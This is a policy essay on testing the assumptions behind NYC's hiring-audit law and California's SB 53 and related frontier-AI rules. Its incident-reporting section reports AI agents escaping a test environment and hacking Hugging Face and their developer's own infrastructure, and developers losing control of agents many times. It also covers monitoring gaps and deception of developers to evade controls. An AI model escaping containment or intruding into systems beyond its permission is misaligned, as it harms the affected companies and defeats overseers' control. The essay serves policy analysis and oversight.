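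Besides paying the auditor, an employer takes on a legal risk. The audit compares how often a tool selects people of each sex and race. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, so the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer may keep using a tool that scores 0.6, but it has to publish that ratio, which could help someone sue the employer.

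We can roughly estimate how likely a penalty must be to make an employer comply. Suppose an audit costs $20,000. The maximum penalty for one continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, so an employer that cared only about money would comply if it expected more than a 3.7% chance of paying the full year's penalty. If publishing the results also brought a 10% chance of a $365,000 settlement, the amount one company paid in 2023 in the first federal case about discrimination by hiring software, complying would cost $56,500 on average. The chance of a penalty would then have to exceed 10%. If 1,000 employers were breaking the law, DCWP would have to impose the maximum penalty on about 100 of them every year.

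Marking the duties misses people the law depends on but gives no duties to. Job applicants have no duties under Local Law 144, but it works as intended only if they read the notices, avoid biased employers and complain about violations. To find such people, the drafter asks who would notice if an employer ignored its duty and what that person would do next, then follows the chain until it reaches someone who can impose a penalty. Here an applicant has to notice that something is missing and complain, the city's hotline has to pass the complaint on, and DCWP has to investigate it competently.

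### Wording a prediction so that it can fail

The assumption "Employers will comply" is too vague to refute. A testable version has an actor, a behaviour, a number, a date and a result that would refute it: "By 5 January 2024, 80% of employers that use a covered tool to fill jobs in New York City will have posted an audit summary. A figure below 50% refutes this."

The 80% is a forecast, while the 50% is the point below which the Council would have wanted a different law, perhaps the original one aimed at vendors. If the true figure were 65%, the forecast would have been poor, but the Council would still have wanted this law. The drafter has to set the 50% threshold in advance, because a law's supporters can later call almost any figure an encouraging start.

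Trying to write this sentence exposes a fault in the law. Nobody can calculate the percentage without knowing how many employers use a covered tool, and the law doesn't require employers to disclose whether they do. A drafter who had spent an hour in 2021 trying to fill in the refuting result would have found that no public evidence could supply it.

Each finished sentence goes into the assumption register with its evidence and its owner. The owner should be an individual, because a group can always say that the idea came from another group, as happened with behavioural fatigue. This is how part of a register for Local Law 144 might have looked in early 2023, with thresholds that are only illustrations:

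| Prediction | Measurement | Refuting result | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers recognise that the law covers their tool | Employers classify tools from written descriptions | More than a quarter get it wrong | Bill's sponsor |
| They commission an audit | Auditors report their client numbers | Fewer than half of covered employers by January 2024 | Bill's sponsor |
| They publish it | Searches of the websites of auditors' clients | Fewer than 80% of audited employers | Bill's sponsor |
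| Applicants see the notice and results | Volunteers search careers pages | Fewer than half succeed in ten minutes | DCWP commissioner |
| Applicants complain, and DCWP hears of it | Test complaints, then real ones | More than one test complaint in ten goes astray | DCWP commissioner |
| DCWP investigates and finds violations | Experts repeat a sample of its reviews | It misses more than a fifth of the problems | DCWP commissioner |

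### Grading the evidence

In 2020 Hans IJzerman and colleagues, most of them psychologists, proposed a scale for judging whether behavioural research is ready for use in policy. They modelled its nine evidence readiness levels on NASA's scale for new technology. At level 1, researchers define the problem with the people who would carry out the policy. At level 2 they ask people in the setting how local conditions might matter, and at level 3 they systematically review existing studies. At level 4 they check that the materials and measurements work in the new setting, at level 5 they weigh benefits and harms with local experts, and at level 6 they estimate the effect in a pilot. They then test how the effect varies between groups and places, first where little is at stake (level 7) and then where more is (level 8). At level 9 the policy is in real use and evaluation continues. IJzerman and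 colleagues regard anything up to level 3 as an educated guess, and would be confident from level 7.

Other behavioural scientists objected. *On the alleged unsuitability of behavioural science for fighting COVID-19* (Springer Nature Communities), whose author runs a research team that works for governments, argues that a government in a crisis can't wait until it is sure, as NASA can by postponing a launch. It adds that even the best policymakers have no use for a nine-point scale and want to know whether there is time and money to gather evidence at all.

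By contrast, Białek, Kowal and a co-author argue in Springer Nature Communities' *Behavioural science is not good enough for building rockets* that a behavioural measure, unlike a rocket, can be worthwhile even if it only partly succeeds, working on some people but not others. They would compare it with what the government would otherwise do, which is often to follow someone's intuition. They also think that measures based on weak research usually fail harmlessly. In one set of 194 repeated psychology studies, significant results in the original direction outnumbered those in the opposite direction by 25 to 1.

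Advice with a low grade can turn out to be right. *A synthesis of evidence for policy from behavioural science during COVID-19* (Ruggeri, Stock and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 747 articles relevant to 19 recommendations that behavioural scientists had published in April 2020. It found evidence on 18 of them, and two separate teams of reviewers agreed that the evidence supported 16. Collins replies in *Behavioral science policy recommendations early in the pandemic were LARGELY CORRECT* that a good score for one paper doesn't show that the field's advice was generally correct. Such a score shows even less about the hunches of people drafting a law, who may not have consulted any research.

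The objections are a good reason not to require level 7 before acting. They are weaker against using the scale as a label in a register, particularly for a law like this one, which the Council passed almost 20 months before enforcement began. A failed law can also do harm. The New York Civil Liberties Union warned in testimony to the Council that the bill would "give cover to vendors" of discriminatory systems (NYCLU, 2020).

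The critics are right that nine levels are too many for a busy committee. Three bands would do for most purposes: guesses (levels 1 to 3), predictions that someone has checked in the setting (4 to 6), and tested predictions (7 to 9). The scale records how much work researchers have done but not what they found, so the register should also note whether the evidence supports each assumption. Local Law 144, for example, relies on applicants, but Wright and colleagues cite research from other fields which found that disclosure helps some people in some circumstances at best, and can backfire. A review of those studies would be level 3 evidence, and it would count against the law.

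### Ranking

Time and money usually allow only a few checks, so the drafter first identifies the critical assumptions. The drafter sets one prediction to its worst plausible value, leaves the others unchanged, and asks whether the Council would still pass the law in its present form. If it would, checking that prediction can wait, however thin the evidence for it. The drafter then ranks the critical assumptions by strength of evidence, starting with those that rest on guesses or have evidence against them. If two have equally strong evidence, the cheaper check goes first.

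Many organisations instead score each assumption's importance and uncertainty from one to five and multiply the scores. This ranks an assumption scored two for importance and five for uncertainty (10 points) above one scored four and two (8 points), even if checking the first could not change any decision.

Changing one prediction at a time can hide a pair of assumptions where each would compensate for the other's failure. Suppose a drafter believes that most employers will comply voluntarily and that complaints will catch the rest. Neither prediction looks critical on its own, because complaints would make up for a shortfall in compliance, and few employers would need catching if most comply. But the law fails if both predictions are wrong, and for Local Law 144 this was quite likely, since an employer that expects no complaints has less reason to comply. So whenever a prediction looks non-critical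 on the first question only because something else would compensate, the drafter should set both to their worst values together.

For Local Law 144, the prediction that employers would recognise when the law covered them should rank first. The other predictions depend on it, the law leaves the judgement to employers, who have the most to gain from deciding they aren't covered, and there was a warning when Cahn (2020), testifying for a privacy group, urged the Council to "dramatically expand" the definition of a covered tool. The predictions that people would complain and that the agency, DCWP, would respond come next. They belong together because DCWP would rely on complaints to find violations. The prediction that employers would publish their audit results follows, since an employer with a bad result has a reason to hide it. The prediction that applicants would understand the audit tables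 can go last, because the law might still do some good if none of them did, provided that employers feared lawyers and regulators who could.

### What employers did

Wright and colleagues trained 155 Cornell students to search for the required documents as a job applicant might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. In October and November 2023, the students checked 391 employers, a random sample drawn mostly from firms that hire Cornell graduates. Eighteen employers had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted a report and 12 had posted a notice.

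The violation rate is the number of employers that broke the law divided by the number it covers, and an outsider knows neither. For the duty to post a report, the search results are consistent with any rate from zero to about 95%. The rate would be zero if the law covered only the 18 employers that posted reports, and about 95% if it covered all 391, because 373 of them posted none.

Wright and colleagues call this null compliance, meaning that nobody outside the company can tell whether a missing document indicates a violation or a lawful exemption. They list seven possible explanations. The employer may have no automated tool, not know about the law, have decided that its tool is exempt, or still be waiting for an auditor. It may also have an audit and be withholding it, perhaps because the result was bad, have sent the notice by email or post, or have put the documents somewhere hard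 to find.

A longer search doesn't solve the problem. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to early November 2024, and ended up with 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to track job applications, but we can't tell from that figure how many use it in a way the law covers.

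The fix is to change the rule. Wright and colleagues suggest defining a covered tool by what it does, such as scoring or ranking applicants, regardless of how much weight the employer says it gives the score. They also want a common repository for audits. Another option is to require every employer that uses such software but considers itself exempt to file a short statement explaining why. Regulators could then check the reasons, and an employer known to use the software would be in violation if it disclosed nothing.

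Employers' own statements suggest that the first prediction, about recognising coverage, was often wrong. Of the 26 employers who replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some were no doubt correct, but several employers had posted statements that they do not rely *solely* on automated tools, which is not enough to exempt them from the law. One published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered.

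The assumption that employers will publish their audits also looks weaker than the assumption that they will commission them. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, and perhaps most, tools on the market fall below that threshold. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. This fits the legal risk identified using the four questions, since an employer may rather risk a fine from the city than hand evidence to a plaintiff. The posted figures can also mislead because many applicants do not give their race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues show that tools that appear to pass could often fail once these applicants are counted.

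Some employers may have responded by giving up the tools. One company told Wright and colleagues that it uses them elsewhere but had chosen not to for jobs based in New York City, to comply with the law. Their conclusion refers to "employers" who say they have stopped, but the survey results describe only this one. They think the law is most likely to change the industry by prompting this kind of rethinking, but nobody knows whether it reduces discrimination. The company's recruiters now make those decisions themselves, and no law requires an audit of them.

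### What applicants and the agency did

The students often failed to find a notice or audit within half an hour, after clicking through an average of 17 pages for the notices and 19 for the audits. They had training and knew what they were looking for, so ordinary applicants would probably do worse. Professional searchers also came up with different counts. Wright and colleagues had found audits from 14 employers within a month of the law's start, while Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, a trade press report dated 13 September, found five.

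In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DCWP had received two complaints about automated hiring tools (Hoodline, 2026). The auditors tested 311, the city's hotline for public services, and 75% of their test calls never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline often sent callers to other agencies, and told one to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law.

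The hotline's failures can't fully explain the low number of complaints. If three-quarters of real complaints had also failed to get through, the two received would imply that people made only about eight, in a city of more than eight million. Most applicants probably never suspected a violation, as one would expect when they can't find the notices.

DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies on its own initiative and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential ones. One company can have several problems, and the auditors called them only potential violations, so the count doesn't mean that 17 companies broke the law. The comparison is more worrying because, according to Timko and Schmidt, DCWP took the 32 companies from lists of employers that had already published audits and so had made some effort. Neither review looked at the employers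 that had posted nothing, where null compliance hides the worst violations.

DCWP's commissioner had already explained part of the difficulty. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told the City Council that her department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the job from the administration in office when the law passed. The department could have asked the city's technology office to help judge tools and audits, but the Comptroller found that it seldom did.

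In its reply to the audit, DCWP said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But with most employers silent and most test calls misrouted, it would have seen none even if violations were common. DCWP agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full, including clearer instructions for complaints. It declined the only recommendation that directly addressed the assumption its enforcement depended on, which was to research why so few people complain.

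These findings describe the agency as it was up to mid-2025. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that DCWP now has a new commissioner, a bigger budget, more staff and a research division, and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. A register should therefore mark the findings as evidence from a different setting until someone repeats the tests.

### Checks the city could have made before July 2023

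The Council passed the law on 10 November 2021, with a start date of 1 January 2023 (New York City Council, *Local Law No. 144 of 2021*, 2021). DCWP then held two rounds of rule-making and postponed the start twice, so it had time for several checks that would have cost almost nothing.

The hotline test required the least work. A dozen ten-minute calls take two hours. DCWP could have made them in June 2023, fixed the operators' instructions and called again.

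The city could also have tested whether employers could tell if the rule covered them. DCWP published a draft rule on 23 December 2022 and held a hearing a month later (DCWP, 2023). During that month, an official could have sent 30 employers and their lawyers descriptions of five hiring tools and asked which ones the draft covered. If they had disagreed about a tool, the definition would have needed more work. DCWP did meet employers, civil rights advocates and auditors at three roundtables, but only in late May 2023, after it had issued the final rule.

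DCWP could have tested whether applicants would see the notices by asking 20 volunteers to look for a sample notice on mock careers pages, which would have taken an afternoon. Students did the searches for the Cornell study for extra credit, and covering all its employers took them at most 310 hours.

DCWP's ability to spot a bad audit was just as easy to test. An expert could have planted faults in ten sample reports and counted how many the staff found. Even asking the commissioner in 2021 who would read the audits might have revealed the lack of expertise that Mayuga described four years later.

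Other predictions could be tested only with real employers under a real law, not in a desk exercise. These included how many companies would pay for an audit and then withhold it, and how many would stop using the tools. The effect on discrimination was even harder to predict, and testing it would have required a pilot that measured discrimination before and after the change.

Connecticut still has time to run the inexpensive checks before its law on automated employment tools takes effect on 1 October 2027. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes the law's framework as derived from laws such as New York's. The law requires notices to applicants and employees but no bias audits, and covers a tool only if its output is a "substantial factor" in a decision. Employers there will again have to judge how much weight they give a score, so the state could ask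 30 of them to classify some sample tools.

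## What AI rules assume about developers

The handful of companies covered by the frontier AI laws know that the rules exist, unlike some of the employers covered by New York City's hiring law. These companies also know far more about their models than any regulator does, and the laws leave many of the important judgements to them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and twelve others, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the idea behind California's SB 53: developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check it. But the advocacy group ARI argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state will have to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions. Weaker checks make the law more dependent on predictions about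 what developers will do unprompted.

### Developers keep their promises

Some AI rules are only promises. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed up in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to have their own staff and outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses, to report publicly on what the models can do, and to protect the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. There was no penalty for breaking these promises, and nobody was responsible for checking that the companies kept them.

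Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats, and answered each one for all 16 companies. A company earned a point only if its own publications, up to the end of 2024, contained enough evidence that it had done what it promised. The average score was about 52%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of them scored zero.

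The companies have a good answer to these figures, because silence was counted as failure. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged the companies to publish anything, and that a company may have sound reasons for not describing how it guards its weights. Some of the 16 companies hardly develop models, so they have few weights to guard. The 17% is 8 points out of a possible 48. The five companies that scored anything (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) earned those 8 points out of a possible 15, which is poor but much less alarming.

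The scores could also be too generous. Because Wang and colleagues used only what companies had published about themselves, a company could earn a point for a programme that exists but works badly. The 52% is therefore the share of promises that an outsider could confirm from the companies' own documents, not the share that the companies kept. Nobody knows how much of the confirmed work the companies would have done without making the promises.

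Developers sometimes slow their own work when no law requires it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run of that training on hold for longer. A Google DeepMind employee quoted in the same article doubted that others would follow, because only the companies in the lead are in a position to slow down, asking, "Do you think xAI would ever slow down voluntarily?" If that is right, whether a developer keeps a promise that puts it at a disadvantage depends partly on what its rivals are doing, and evidence from a year when it was well ahead may not apply once it falls behind.

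A newer promise would make a better test than the White House commitments. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to letting independent evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Evaluators have done this only twice. In March 2026, one person from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent three weeks probing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. That summer, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI, but they could not query the model they were investigating. "Access" therefore needs a definition before anyone can judge whether a company has granted it. An assumption register might contain this entry: "By 30 June 2027, evaluators who can query any internal model they ask for will have published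 a detailed report on each company." The heads of xAI and Microsoft have expressed only general support for the idea, which is too vague to test.

### Safety frameworks bind the companies that write them

SB 53 tries to turn promises into duties by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts among the signs of a consensus on this approach. If frameworks don't bind the companies that write them, every state that copies the approach will have the same weakness.

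The penalty for a violation is at most $1 million. Even a developer that barely counts as large, with $500 million in annual revenue, takes in that much in under 18 hours. A company with a valuable model ready to launch would not delay it to avoid one such fine, though it might worry about several fines or the publicity.

A developer can also rewrite its framework, which it must review every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The wording seems to allow a company to relax a safeguard and release a model before it discloses or explains the change.

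In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how well developers explain such changes. Zhu collected every public version they could find of twelve developers' frameworks. Seven developers had published more than one version, and Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions. For each of 710 commitments, Zhu recorded whether it had changed in a way that mattered, for example by covering fewer models or by replacing "must" with "may". Zhu then checked whether a reader could have learned of the change from the developer's own changelog or announcement.

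Four of the pairs, all from xAI, had no changelog or announcement to check. In the other eight, developers made 392 material changes. They clearly disclosed 140 of these, mentioned 134 too vaguely for a reader to know what had changed or in which direction, and left out 118. Zhu's main figure, that 64% of changes were silent, includes both the vague and the omitted ones. Counting only the omitted ones gives 30%.

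Most of the changes gave developers more freedom. Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Developers were also less open about these changes, 70% of which were silent by the stricter measure, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. For example, Google DeepMind had defined one danger threshold partly by whether AI was speeding up research to roughly twice the 2020–2024 rate. The new version mentions only "historical rates", which is much harder to check, and DeepMind described its thresholds as sharpened in its announcement.

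The study's largest weakness is who did the coding. Claude, a model made by one of the companies under study, produced the first set of codes, and other runs and versions of Claude did all the checks. Zhu settled the disputed cases, but no second person coded anything independently. The models and Zhu often disagreed about whether a disclosure was clear or vague, so the 64% is less reliable than the 30%. On a sample of fifty commitments, two other Claude models put the stricter rate at 52% and 55%, compared with 58% by Zhu's codes, so the disagreement does not change the overall finding.

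A "silent" change is still public, and anyone who kept a copy of the old text can compare it with the new one. A weaker commitment is also not always more dangerous, since a company may drop a test because it revealed nothing. Anthropic published marked-up copies showing every change for five of its seven revisions. It did not publish one for the largest revision, but it explained at length why it was loosening commitments it had made unilaterally. A regulator could reasonably accept an explanation like that, but it also needs a list of the changes, which SB 53 does not require. Zhu found no sign that the law's duty to justify changes has made developers more open. The stricter rate was 60% for revisions completed before the law took effect and 67% for those after, though with only eight pairs, that difference could easily be chance.

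A framework can also fail to constrain a developer because people disagree about what it means. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaching its framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) sets out both sides. OpenAI had classified the model as a "high" cybersecurity risk, the first of its models to receive that rating. The Midas Project argued that the framework therefore required special safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

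OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance". It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model is both a high cybersecurity risk and able to work on its own for long periods. Its internal tests and expert judgement had indicated that this model did not meet both conditions. OpenAI accepted that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. It also accepted that it had no definitive way to measure this kind of autonomy. A lawyer at Encode, another advocacy group, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

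OpenAI's reading may well be correct, but OpenAI wrote the framework and decided what the unclear sentence meant. It published that interpretation on the day of the release and judged by its own substitute tests that the model fell outside the requirement. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks, so a developer may gain from writing vaguely. California's Attorney General, the only official who can seek a penalty, would not say whether his office was investigating.

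In September, the Midas Project made a second allegation, that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and did not publish them for its Astra models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). This allegation should be easier to settle, because checking whether a company has published a document is simpler than determining whether a model has long-range autonomy. People who write frameworks, or laws about them, could make enforcement much easier by preferring commitments that are as simple to check as publication.

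### Serious incidents get reported

SB 53's 15-day reporting duty covers only critical safety incidents. The text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or injury;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
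- harm results from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the intrusion, but California's SB 53 did not require it to. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state's position was that the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold.

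A break-in at a software company can be serious without injuring anyone, and only an extraordinarily destructive one would cost $1 billion. The drafters foresaw cyberattacks by AI systems acting without human supervision, but they listed them as a possible cause of catastrophe only at that scale.

To report the intrusion under the remaining provision, which covers deception, OpenAI would have had to conclude that its agents had deceived the company rather than simply got past a barrier, that the test was not designed to provoke such behaviour, and that what happened showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company could honestly reject any of these conclusions.

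The law therefore also assumed that any incident the state needed to know about would either hurt people or involve this sort of deception. That assumption is now known to be false, and California can fix the law only by changing its definition of an incident. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks the governor was wrong to veto his broader bill, SB 1047, and sign this narrower one.

OpenAI responded by asking for a stricter law. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, and The Next Web reported the request in August. It was the first from a major AI developer to change SB 53. OpenAI wants the law to require developers to monitor models still in training or evaluation for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information. This definition doesn't require anyone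 to be hurt, so a reporting duty based on it would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion. One journalist suggested that OpenAI was advertising how capable its unreleased models were while taking credit for restraint, but the proposal would close the gap in the law whatever OpenAI's motive.

OpenAI's definition would still miss an attack on the developer itself, because such an attack has no third party. Yet an AI system that gains control of the computers used to train and monitor it may be more dangerous than one that breaks into another company. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit against OpenAI in November, alleges that OpenAI's agents also compromised the company's internal infrastructure.

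A better definition would not have helped OpenAI notice the intrusion. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it, days later. As in New York, the reporting deadline runs only from when the developer knows of an incident, so a company with poor monitoring can comply fully and report very little. OpenAI is probably not unusual. METR's three-week visit to Anthropic found several weaknesses in its agent monitoring that the company had not known about. A rule on how well developers must monitor their models may therefore do more good here than a shorter deadline.

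We can also learn less from OpenAI's openness because Hugging Face already knew about the break-in and could have announced it at any time, so OpenAI had little to gain by staying quiet. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, when the subject was already in the news. This is good evidence that developers will disclose incidents that an outsider has discovered or that their competitors are also admitting to, but much weaker evidence about incidents that only the developer knows of.

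The Attorney General alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company has refused to provide detailed information about all of them. Some of these incidents may have been trivial, such as an agent opening a file it had no permission to read, and a company that logs every small lapse will have a higher count than one that logs only disasters. But only someone who has seen the details can tell whether any of them should have been reported.

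California's own figures will not settle this soon. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, must publish an anonymised summary each year from 1 January 2027, but the individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law. If the first summary contains no incidents, developers may have had none, failed to notice them, decided in good faith that none met the definition, or broken the law by not reporting them. This problem of null compliance also made Local Law 144 hard to assess. California could reduce it by also requiring developers to report near misses, or at least to state each quarter how many times they lost control of a model and decided not to file a report. Large developers already have to send the office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, so adding this number would take them very little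 work.

### Employees will speak up

If a company ignores its own framework or hides an incident, its staff are most likely to know. ARI's criticism of SB 53 implies that employees matter even more than the drafters may have intended, because a tip from an employee may be the only thing that prompts an investigation where the state has no regular way to check. Even if the predictions that developers will follow their frameworks and report their incidents are both wrong, little harm may result as long as employees reliably report the failures, but nothing compensates if employees stay silent.

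SB 53 gives some employees of AI developers strong protection. A developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" for reporting a danger or a violation to the Attorney General, to a federal authority, or to a manager or colleague with the authority to deal with it. If the employee sues and shows that the report probably contributed to a dismissal, the developer has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and show the reports to their directors every quarter.

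The difficulty is who the law covers and what they can report. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to the bill narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

California's general whistleblower law protects an engineer who reports a violation of SB 53, even if the engineer only maintains test servers and has no formal responsibility for safety. But SB 53's own protection for people who report a danger, rather than a violation, applies only to covered employees. Even they need reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific and substantial and results from a catastrophic risk, which means harm to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. The same threshold kept the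 Hugging Face intrusion out of the reporting rules, and an employee who had warned in June 2026 that OpenAI's agents might break into another company would have had trouble qualifying for protection.

It also matters whom an employee tells. Suppose a safety researcher tells an outside evaluator such as METR about a weakness in the company's monitoring, and the company then fires the researcher. The company says the researcher broke its confidentiality policy, but the researcher says the real reason was the warning.

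Both accounts could be partly true, because someone can break a confidentiality rule while raising a genuine concern. SB 53 might not help to resolve such a dispute. The law protects disclosures to a list of recipients that does not include outside evaluators, although the companies now want those evaluators to work in their offices. Embedded evaluators learn a great deal from interviews and informal conversations with staff, and they will learn less if employees are unsure which of those conversations could get them fired. A short amendment adding approved evaluators to the list would remove the doubt.

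Whether other employees speak up depends more on which account they believe than on which is right. If the researcher's former colleagues conclude that raising concerns is dangerous, they will raise fewer, even if the company acted for the reason it gave. If most of them accept the company's explanation, the dismissal may have little effect.

Some evidence suggests that people in the industry are willing to say unwelcome things. The Next Web reports that 1,134 AI insiders signed an appeal in July 2026 asking the US government for a way to slow the race between companies. The Attorney General's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees warning of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI in the very near term. But signing a public statement about the whole industry with a thousand others carries little personal risk and requires no confidential information, whereas an employee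 who acts alone in telling the authorities that their employer has broken the law may end their career.

A survey could ask staff whether they know about the state's hotline and whether they think they count as covered employees. People can answer these factual questions accurately. Asking whether they would report a violation is less useful, especially since the honest answer may be unflattering. Starting in January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual summary of reports from covered employees, which will give the first official indication of how many come forward.

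### Companies neither leave nor stay just under a threshold

Companies often warn that a strict law will drive business away. OpenAI and other large technology companies opposed SB 1047, arguing that it would chill the AI economy. If developers moved out of a safety law's reach, the state would lose jobs without making the public safer.

A developer probably could not avoid state AI laws by moving its head office. California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power it uses to train models and does not mention where it is based. New York's RAISE Act covers models that a company deploys in New York, wherever it trained them. A developer that moved to Texas but kept its customers in California and New York would most likely still have to comply with both laws. To avoid them, it would have to give up two of the largest markets in the country, which would cost far more than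 writing a safety framework.

Developers' threats are a poor guide to how they will respond to regulation. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company would try to comply with the EU's AI Act but would stop operating in Europe if it could not. Two days later he said that it had no plans to leave. OpenAI's position also shifted in the United States. It did not support California's SB 53 until the governor had signed it, but it has since backed stronger versions in New York and Illinois and asked California for a stricter one. Because this is one company's response to laws that mainly require it to publish documents and file reports, we can infer little from it about what developers would do if a law forced them to delay a profitable model by six months.

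Staying just below a threshold is cheaper than leaving, and companies do it in other fields. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found unusually many companies with 49 employees in France, where a set of labour rules begins at 50. SB 53 has two such thresholds: 10^26 computing operations for a frontier model, and $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year for a large developer.

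Companies at the frontier have little reason to train a much smaller model to avoid a law, because they would have to abandon the competition they exist to win. A young company just over the computing threshold also has little reason to, because the civil penalties apply only to large developers. A company that is already rich but trains relatively modest models, such as a phone maker or a bank, does have a motive. If its next model would take 1.05 × 10^26 operations, it could cut the training run by 5%, lose very little performance, and avoid the whole law. Whether that matters depends on how dangerous a model of that size can be, which will change as developers learn to do more with less computing power.

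An outsider would find it hard to tell whether developers are keeping models just under the computing threshold. SB 53 requires developers to publish the languages a model supports, its release date and its intended uses, but not how much computing power went into it, even though that number determines whether the law applies. To count AI models just under 10^26 operations, researchers have to rely on estimates or on what developers choose to disclose, whereas economists can count French companies with 49 employees from official records.

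Some companies will fall outside the rules without intending to avoid them, so not every capable model below the threshold is evidence of avoidance. A start-up whose annual revenue passes $500 million in March 2027 does not become a large developer until January 2028, so it could sell a powerful model for the rest of 2027 with no duty to publish a framework. A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a much larger one. The small model's computing total includes any later fine-tuning of it, but apparently not the computing power used to train the larger model.

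California could correct this when its Department of Technology makes its first recommendations, due by 1 January 2027, on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. Under the law, the department must consider whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered. The simplest way to allow such checks would be to require every company with more than $500 million in revenue to report its largest model's computing total to the state, even if the company believes it falls below the computing threshold.

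## What AI rules assume about users and the public

Some AI rules work only if people outside the AI companies behave in certain ways. For example, a bank employee has to notice when a credit-scoring system misjudges a customer, a voter has to be more sceptical of a video with an AI label, and a lonely teenager has to log off after seeing a pop-up reminder that a chatbot isn't human. These assumptions are easier to test than assumptions about the few frontier developers, because researchers can recruit a thousand bank employees and randomly assign them to groups.

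### A person overseeing an AI system will catch its errors

The AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They should also "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. The July 2026 amendment delayed this duty along with the other high-risk rules, and Cooley gives a date of 2 August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities.

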